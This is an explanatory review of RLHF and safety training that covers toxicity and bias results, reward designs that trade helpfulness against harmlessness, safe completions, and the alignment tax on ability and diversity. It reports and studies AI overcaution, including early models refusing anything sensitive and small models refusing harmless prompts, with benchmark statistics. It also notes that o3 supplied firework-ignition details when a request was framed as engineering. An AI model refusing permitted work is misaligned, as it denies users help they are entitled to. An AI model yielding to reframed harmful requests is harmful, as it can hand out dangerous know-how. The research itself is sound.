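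OpenAI claimed that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this is true only when the models are told to be respectful. The average toxicity score fell by just 16 per cent in that condition, so the 25 per cent figure probably counts outputs above some threshold. Labellers also rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts, and they too found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the instruction and about as toxic without it.

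This is to be expected when labellers reward helpfulness above all. A customer can make such a model safer by instructing it to be polite, but a user who asks for abuse also gets more of it.

The labellers rated the SFT model, which only imitated demonstrations, as the least toxic. They also liked its continuations least and thought they followed on from the prompts worst. It may have written very little. A model that writes almost nothing has little chance to be toxic, so a toxicity score means little without some measure of whether the text was useful.

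### Why the bias results are hard to interpret

Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement in bias. They used two sets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the sentences in each pair. For example, two sentences might differ only in whether an engineer is "he" or "she". If the model gives one sentence a share *p* of the pair's total probability, the entropy in bits is:

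H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An even split has an entropy of 1 and counts as unbiased. A 92 to 8 split has an entropy of about 0.4, and certainty has an entropy of 0.

| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, none | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, none | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.243 |

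Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made it more biased by this measure. But entropy doesn't depend on which sentence the model prefers, so a model that gives "she" 92 per cent for every engineer gets the same score as one that gives "he" 92 per cent. Entropy measures how certain a model is, and fine-tuning can make a model more certain about almost everything. The SFT model, which had trained on its demonstrations 16 times and become overconfident about wording, has the lowest entropy in every row. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pattern of bias wasn't clear.

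Bai and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found that their large RLHF models had much the same gender biases as ordinary language models set to choose more probable words. RLHF made the models write more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences between groups had changed. On a third test, none of the models looked particularly biased, even those with no safety training, and the researchers took this as a sign that the test was inadequate. Both teams' results suggest that RLHF in 2022 hadn't removed the base model's biases, but neither team's measurements are good enough to establish that it made those biases worse.

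### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

OpenAI left the problem of harmful requests for later, but Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and measured how much the two goals conflict. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 per cent.

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa, because it systematically ranked responses the wrong way round. If someone asks for a plan to rob a bank, for example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will score a detailed plan above a refusal. One trained only on harmlessness makes the opposite mistake and may score an evasive reply above a good answer about tax returns.

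Mixing the data largely solved this for big reward models. Bai and colleagues suspect that such a model first classifies a request as reasonable or not and then applies the appropriate standard, and that larger models are better at the first step. In another experiment, giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

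Even if a reward model accurately scores both helpfulness and harmlessness, the policy trained on it may not achieve both. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers traced this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can score well on a harmful prompt by recognising it and writing something like "I can't answer that," whereas being helpful requires a different good answer to every request. The policy therefore reached the highest harmlessness scores while its helpfulness could still improve considerably, and training continued on both. The way the red-team dialogues were collected also meant that the data had few examples of a better response to a harmful request than refusal.

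Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The final model still avoided some innocuous questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters. It did answer other sensitive questions. When asked whether people with mental illness are "crazy", it answered no and explained why.

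Harmlessness training didn't seem to make models much less helpful on ordinary requests. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose good answers to fairly easy prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's answers to the writers' 56 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model trained only to be helpful. This ordering didn't fit the team's other rankings, so it is weak evidence that harmlessness training helped, but it shows no sign of a large loss in helpfulness. The model trained only for helpfulness was far easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour.

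### Separate scores for help and harm

Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, instead of having a single model judge two conflicting qualities. The policy received the safety score as its reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it received the helpfulness score.

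The rule stops an answer's helpfulness from offsetting its danger. But on a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count at all, so a bare refusal and a thoughtful explanation of the risks can receive the same reward. Training then does little to teach the policy to give the explanation, which is harder to learn.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness and harmlessness, starting at the labelling stage. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses twice, once for each quality. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a worker could rank a detailed answer first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness, without deciding which quality mattered more.

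Workers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of safety comparisons, but only 61.7 per cent when they had to give a single overall preference. So part of the disagreement in ordinary preference data may come from people weighing the same qualities differently.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The labels matter because rankings alone don't give the scores a meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues therefore add a term to the cost model's loss for each response:

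−log σ(s × C)

Here s is +1 if the worker marked the response as harmful and −1 if not. A harmless response with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with a cost of +2 adds 2.13, so training pushes the costs of harmless responses below zero and those of harmful ones above it.

With that zero point, the developers can state the aim as maximising help within a limit on harm:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

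A larger d makes the limit stricter. In practice, training maximises R − λ(C + d) and adjusts λ, the weight on harm, as it goes. When the policy's average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the policy is safely within the limit, λ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. Anthropic's early models became too cautious, but under this method a policy that has already learned to refuse bank robbers gains little from further caution.

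Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Meta's first Llama. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. People also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with Alpaca. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low or high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the other's expense, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one.

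Alpaca was not very helpful to begin with, so its gains in helpfulness are probably larger than those of a well-trained assistant would be. Many of the test prompts came from the 14 harm categories or from attacks on the model, so the results don't show how the model treated harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, so with d at zero the policy is within the limit despite one very harmful answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later variants that try to fix this. One requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the limit, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and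 balances reward against cost while the model generates a response.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In an example from *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a model refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. A model may also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the Python example, a model trained to reject more harmful prompts often starts to reject harmless ones that look similar.

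The best-known early test was XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. The later OR-Bench has many more borderline prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran both tests and two others on 21 models whose weights are public.

On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.2 per cent of safe prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.4 per cent. OR-Bench produced much larger differences:

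| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the idea of a trade-off, since one is strict and the other permissive. But Qwen does well on both measures, and Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two failures was practically zero (−0.03), so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is safe.

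A trade-off can exist even if comparisons between models don't show one. Models differ both in how cautious they are and in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. More caution means fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests, while better judgement reduces both errors, so the two effects can cancel out in a correlation. Within a single model, more caution still seems to reduce helpfulness. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared safety training methods on the same reasoning models. One method, R2D, made them refuse most harmful requests but also many more harmless ones. Another, SafeChain, had the opposite result. The paper's new method did better on both kinds of request, though it still caused some over-refusal, and any loss of reasoning ability would be a further drawback.

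Models refuse harmless prompts more often on some subjects than on others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond when a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, saying that a response might seem discriminatory. Perspective API makes a similar mistake when it scores the sentence "I'm a gay man" as toxic. Some models protected other groups poorly. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0 per cent of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any combination of model and group.

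AI judges classified all of these responses. Two judges from different model families largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful answers, so the table's middle column is more reliable than its last. Most of the models are small, and none is among the strongest of 2026. The figures are current evidence that the problem persists in models people can download, but they don't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

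### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to answer a request fully if it seems acceptable and to decline it otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this failing in OpenAI's o3 model. o3 gave full specifications for the electrical setup needed to set off a firework composition from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a slightly blunter version asked for the same information. Its response depended on the apparent intent of the request, even though the answer carried the same risk in both cases.

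OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, grades the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving safe general guidance, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model gives each response a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, based on OpenAI's written policy, and severe violations get 0. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. The reward is:

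r = *h* × *s*

A response can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it serves the user's underlying goal in some other way, such as by suggesting a safer method. With invented scores, a request about hazardous chemistry might work out like this:

| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Good answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
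| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the scores keeps a dangerous answer's total low, however helpful it is. Unlike a limit on average harm, this penalty applies to each response separately. Multiplying also makes a bare refusal a poor choice, whereas refusal training would reward it as fully correct.

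Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of the training. They graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. It was slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts.

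Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scoring makes this gain less impressive. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response that adds general safety information scores 2, so a model trained to add such information will almost automatically score higher.

Human reviewers provide better evidence. Three to five people compared the two versions' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the new version's responses as safe, and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

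GPT-5's advantage over o3 was bigger. On automatic grading, it was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7 per cent of them could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. However, GPT-5 is more capable than o3 and differs from it in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be due to safe completions. The controlled experiment is a fairer test of the method, and the safety gains there were small.

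Safe completions don't always give users more of what they ask for. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld every number and offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template with the values left blank, so a licensed technician would have got more from o3. OpenAI also still has the model judge intent to some extent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

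### Where developers stand in 2026

Bare refusal is no longer generally considered ideal. GPT-5 uses safe completions, and according to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic reported a similar preference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favouring more helpful responses that still follow its policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain a refusal and suggest something safer. Its own method leaves the decision to refuse unchanged, but alters the model's internal activity while it writes so that the refusal is more constructive. That would help a user with a dangerous request find a better option, but not the programmer whose harmless question the model had wrongly refused.

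Over-refusal is still a frequent result of safety training, according to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026), which lists two kinds of remedy. Some developers change the training, for example by adding a stage that teaches the model to tell harmful prompts from similar harmless ones. Others leave the training alone and adjust the parts of the model that produce refusals. Both can work, but researchers still only partly understand why a model refuses harmless requests when every safety label in its training data was correct.

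## How much ability is lost, and at which stage?

Measured losses range from none to about half of a model's score. The largest InstructGPT model trained with PPO alone scored a third to a half lower than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, though it did better on other tests. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF. A reasoning model lost half its score in mathematics and science after brief training to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning probably caused most of InstructGPT's loss, but part of the loss was only a change in how the model answered, and showing the model worked examples could reverse that part.

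### What counts as a loss

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a simple difference:

tax = score before alignment training − score after it

The measured loss depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Suppose a model scores 60 as a base model, 55 after supervised fine-tuning and 52 after reinforcement learning. The loss is 8 points measured from the base model but only 3 from the fine-tuned one. Ouyang and colleagues started from the base model, GPT-3, while some later researchers start from a model that already follows instructions.

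The definition also misses some losses of ability. An average score can stay level when translation gets worse but arithmetic improves, and abilities that nobody tested can decline without affecting any score. Most tests sample only one answer per question, so they can't detect whether a model has started giving everyone the same answer.

A lower score also doesn't identify the cause, because a model that refuses a chemistry question gets the same mark as one that can no longer answer it correctly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues concentrate on one possibility, that safety training changes parameters that other abilities depend on. They accept that the cause could also be the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals or the sensitivity of the tests themselves.

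### InstructGPT's losses by stage

Ouyang and colleagues ran their models on ten public tests of ability. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' results on eight of them, first with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with examples (4 to 15 for most tests). The PPO model is the version without GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | GPT-3, with examples | SFT, with examples | PPO, with examples |
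|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a text) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about one text) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
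| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
| SST (whether a comment is positive) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

All scores are out of 100. The first four measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer, and the rest give the percentage of correct choices. WSC has only 104 questions, so its scores are noisy. Scores on the other two tests, which cover summarisation, improve slightly after training, but the paper reports identical figures for both tests at every model size, which is almost certainly a copying error.

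The losses occur at different stages on different tests. In translation, the SFT model is 2 points behind GPT-3, while the PPO model is about 15 behind. On QuAC, the SFT model beats GPT-3, but the PPO model does much worse. On DROP without examples in the prompt, most of the loss is already present in the SFT model. RTE shows a gain instead, with the PPO model 14 points ahead of GPT-3.

PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the table, so the columns don't show one model's history from left to right. The SFT model in the table had trained on the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO's starting model had trained on them only twice. Ouyang and colleagues give no test scores for that starting model. On SQuADv2 without examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model scored 36.9 and the PPO model of the same size scored 45.4. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to have raised the score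 that much at this size when it apparently did so much damage at the largest. More likely, PPO started from a model that had lost less ability than the SFT model in the table.

In one long training run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original text mixed in throughout, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's. So the gentler fine-tuning probably reduced ability little or not at all, at least at that size. If the same holds for the largest model, reinforcement learning caused more of the PPO model's loss than the table suggests, and the SFT column mainly shows the loss from training on the demonstrations 16 times.

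### Has the ability gone, or is it only hidden?

On DROP, the SFT model scores 11.7 points below GPT-3 when the prompt contains no examples, but 0.6 points above it when examples are included. The SFT model can evidently still do the task about as well as GPT-3, so something other than lost ability must explain its lower score without examples.

The answer format is the likeliest one. In the paper's sample question, a passage lists the share of a city's population in each age group, and the model must name the group with the second most people. The reference answer is "25 to 44". The score for an answer is roughly:

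2 × words in common / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

An assistant might reply, "The second most people were aged 25 to 44." This is correct, but only three of its nine words match the three-word reference answer, so it scores 2 × 3 / (9 + 3), or 50 per cent. Demonstrations written in full sentences could lower a model's score by teaching it to answer this way, without making it any worse at reading. Four solved passages in the prompt show that the answer should be a few words.

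Examples in the prompt recover only part of the lost ability. With them, the PPO model's gap on DROP shrinks by about half, from 14.4 points to 7.5, but its gap shrinks only from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuADv2 and from about 15 to 13 in translation.

Even these remaining gaps may be partly due to format. The researchers cut off each answer at the first line break, so a model that wrote "Here is the translation:" and then started a new line would get almost no credit. They don't report how often answers lost credit this way. Format is a worse explanation for the gap on HellaSwag, where the model doesn't write an answer. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible continuations, and the PPO model still scored 3 to 4 points lower than GPT-3.

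A developer can test whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it by trying progressively stronger remedies. The simplest is to change the instruction, for example by asking for only the answer, in as few words as possible. The next is to add worked examples. For a fair comparison, the fine-tuned model and the base model need the same help, because examples also raise the base model's score.

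If a gap remains, brief retraining can help show whether the model has lost knowledge. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the PPO model on a few hundred French sentences with their translations, then tests it on sentences containing words that weren't among them. The retraining can't have taught the model those words, so if it translates them correctly, it must have already known them. If the PPO model still lags well behind GPT-3 after both get the same retraining, it has probably lost some of its knowledge of French. Ouyang and colleagues don't report such an experiment, so their results don't show how much of the translation loss was permanent.

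If a prompt restores the old score, the ability was still there. Failing to restore it is less conclusive, because the developer may not have found the right prompt.

If an ability is hidden rather than lost, a customer who types only a question still gets a worse answer. But a hidden ability is much easier to restore, because a developer can do it with better instructions or a little more training.

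### Do larger models lose less?

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the alignment tax depends on model size. They compared their models before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models got much worse. Without examples in the prompt, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA. With examples, they did about the same as before. Bai and colleagues call the improvement an "alignment bonus".

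The bonus may be less significant than it sounds. RLHF probably taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was wanted, which examples in the prompt also make clear. If it had given them new knowledge or better reasoning, they should have improved when the prompt included examples too.

Their coding results support this. They took models fine-tuned on Python and trained them with RLHF on ordinary conversations that contained hardly any code. The 52-billion-parameter model then solved more programming problems than before, while smaller models solved fewer. But the model without RLHF did slightly better still when given a well-designed prompt.

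OpenAI's results don't follow the same pattern. The table compares GPT-3 with the PPO model of the same size, without examples:

| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 52.0 → 45.4 | 58.7 → 47.4 | 64.3 → 43.7 |
| DROP | 17.7 → 14.7 | 20.0 → 12.3 | 27.5 → 13.1 |
| French to English | 30.7 → 19.9 | 35.0 → 25.2 | 38.9 → 24.2 |
| HellaSwag | 54.9 → 50.7 | 67.3 → 64.6 | 78.1 → 74.3 |

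On the first two tests, the largest model lost the most. After training, it was worse at SQuADv2 than the smallest PPO model.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's biggest losses were on tests where the model writes its own answer and the scorer compares the wording with a reference answer, whereas Anthropic (Bai et al.) relied heavily on multiple choice. Anthropic also listed the options in the prompt, which the team says helps large models and hurts small ones. But the results also differed on HellaSwag, which both teams used. OpenAI's models got worse at every size, while Anthropic's large models improved.

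The reward models are another possible cause. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy. Anthropic's had up to 52 billion, and Bai and colleagues found that larger ones were more robust during reinforcement learning. They also note that their workers had mostly judged answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback suited models of that size best. Neither team varied these factors separately, so we can't safely conclude that size alone protects a model from losing ability.

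GPT-4 is the largest model with a public comparison of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, with worked examples in the prompt. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model averaged 74.0 per cent.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7. Thirteen scores rose and 15 fell. Most of this is probably chance, because many of the exams are short. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers. The score on the longest exam, a medical one with 1,080 questions, fell by 3.2 points, or about 34 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. But across all the exams, the model after RLHF got only about 7 fewer questions right out of 3,338.

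This is good evidence that RLHF didn't erase much of what GPT-4 knew. OpenAI left out longer answers because it thought its way of collecting them favoured models that follow instructions. The comparison also doesn't cover translation, where InstructGPT had lost a lot of ability. There seems to be no equally detailed public comparison for the leading companies' strongest models of 2026.

### The tax grows with the reward

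Testing a model only before and after training doesn't show when it lost ability. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a model repeatedly during training. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In each round of training after that, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The researchers used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those answers.

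Over ten rounds, the average reward went up while translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first but eventually fell below its starting level. A developer who stopped early might therefore report a gain in common-sense question answering alongside losses in the other two.

The long InstructGPT run is consistent with this. The 1.3-billion-parameter model initially scored higher than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP, but after twice the usual amount of training it scored slightly lower, even though the training included GPT-3's pretraining text throughout.

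During this decline, unlike in over-optimisation, the answers can keep improving by the labellers' standards. If the prompts contain hardly any French, a policy that forgets French loses little reward. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent the forgetting, because it can only score answers to the prompts it receives.

Lin and colleagues used the fine-tuned model as the baseline for measuring the alignment tax, so their curve leaves out any ability the model lost while learning to follow instructions. Both their original model and the 7-billion-parameter model they extended the work to were also small. If Bai and colleagues are right about size, both are in the range where the tax is worst.

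### Lost variety

More than half of the requests from InstructGPT's customers were for generated text or brainstorming. For these tasks, it matters whether repeated attempts produce different ideas, and a test that scores one answer per question can't measure that.

Suppose one model has a 30 per cent chance of solving any problem on each try, while a second always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the others. On a standard test with one try per problem, the second model scores higher, at 40 per cent against about 30. But if each model gets ten tries per problem, the first solves 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and the second still solves 40 per cent.

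*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared an SFT model with one trained further by PPO, both based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. The PPO model's summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The models were about equal on a third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries imply or contradict each other.

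Summaries of *different* texts also became somewhat more alike, which suggests that the PPO model had developed a particular style. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model didn't have this effect on wording or meaning. So the reward model alone can't explain the effect, and something about the reinforcement learning must have contributed.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model also beat the SFT model, both on Reddit posts like those it had trained on and on news articles, which it had not trained on. In a separate set of models trained to follow instructions, the one trained with PPO had its biggest advantage on unfamiliar requests with several steps. Less variety isn't always a loss, because if a post makes one main point, 16 good summaries should all mention it.

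When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, both quality and variety fell. In early tests on the instruction-following models, they saw no meaningful difference in variety, but their measures suit single sentences better than long answers.

Both models in the summary experiment had already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the experiment couldn't show whether that stage also reduces variety. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tests three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the base model Mistral, the same model after SFT, and Zephyr, which also had DPO. Each later version was trained from the one before it, unlike the models in InstructGPT's columns. Each version answered each of 200 questions ten times, and the researchers sorted the answers into clusters with similar wording.

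| Stage | Average number of clusters | Questions with all ten answers in one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| SFT and DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |

The paper attributes the loss mainly to DPO, but this is based on the last column, where the comparison is 3 questions for SFT and 8 for DPO. Measured by the average number of clusters, the two stages caused about the same loss. The loss is also small for this model, whereas for Qwen3-14B, another model in the study, all ten answers fell into a single cluster on 28.5 per cent of questions.

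Results from other models differ on which stage reduces ability more. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 study of variety in story writing, tests two sizes of the open model OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced variety by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent. In August 2026, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* still described it as unclear whether answers start to converge during preference training or earlier. The stage probably depends on the data and settings, so there may be no general answer.

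Users can't easily restore the lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research in which raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, didn't recover what training had removed. It also cites a finding that, with enough attempts at each problem, base models can solve more problems than models trained with verifiable rewards. In this respect, the base models are much like the first model in the invented example.

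Anthropic's coding results are an exception. Bai and colleagues gave their 52-billion-parameter models up to 100 attempts at each programming problem, using the best temperature for each model, and the RLHF model solved more problems however many attempts were allowed. So a model's solutions can become less varied while it solves more problems, provided the solutions it stops producing are mostly wrong.

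### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models can lose more ability, because later training can disrupt the long chains of intermediate steps they depend on. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason, separately on two datasets of 1,000 harmful requests each. DirectRefusal pairs every request with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal, while the responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning about the particular request.

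The reasoning score below is the average on a mathematics competition, a broader set of mathematics problems and a set of very difficult science questions. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic classifier.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
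| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The model gave harmful answers far more often after it learned to reason. DirectRefusal reversed this almost completely, but left the model worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

Ability that took a large effort to build apparently disappeared after ten minutes of training on eight chips. A loss that fast is reason to suspect that much of the ability was hidden rather than lost. DirectRefusal contains 1,000 examples of thinking briefly and then declining, and the model trained on them five times. It may have learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics, or to refuse some of the test questions. Huang and colleagues didn't try to recover the ability with different prompts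 or retraining, so their results don't show how much was hidden.

The tax also varied between models. On the science questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score fell only from 55.6 to 54.5 after training on SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, so they resembled the model's own reasoning. They describe a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but a third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on the same questions and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

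The models learned to imitate fixed responses without a reward model, so this was not RLHF, and the training data included no ordinary requests. DeepSeek's own procedure for R1 had a second stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues show how much damage a crude safety stage can do, which is useful for anyone adapting an open model, but their figures are a poor guide to how much ability a model loses when its developer trains it carefully.

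Researchers still treated the problem as open in late 2026. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes a safety training stage with verifiable rewards that is meant to preserve reasoning ability. It measures any loss by comparing the model's reasoning scores just before and after this stage, so the method succeeds only if the score does not fall.

Studies also disagree about which kind of safety data reduces ability least. Huang and colleagues found that the long reasoning in SafeChain gave the better trade-off. With SafeChain, s1.1 lost about a quarter of a point on reasoning for each percentage-point drop in harmful answers, compared with half a point with DirectRefusal. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave the better balance. Both results could be right if length isn't what matters. DirectRefusal's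 reasoning is short, but it is also identical for every request, so a model can learn to repeat it without considering the request.

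## Which methods reduce the loss of ability, and what do they cost?

OpenAI kept training InstructGPT on GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the ability it had lost. This doubled the training time and required data that outsiders don't have. Later methods need fewer resources. Developers can average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, remove the part of each update that would damage other abilities, or use different rewards for different kinds of prompt. Models also seem to lose less ability when they train on their own answers, although this is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT's results.

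### Mixing in the original training text

The method that Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx adds one term to the usual objective, which is the reward minus the KL penalty:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's training text, and log π(z) is higher when the policy predicts that passage better. If some of the passages are in French, an update that raises the reward but makes the policy worse at predicting French now lowers the log π(z) term.

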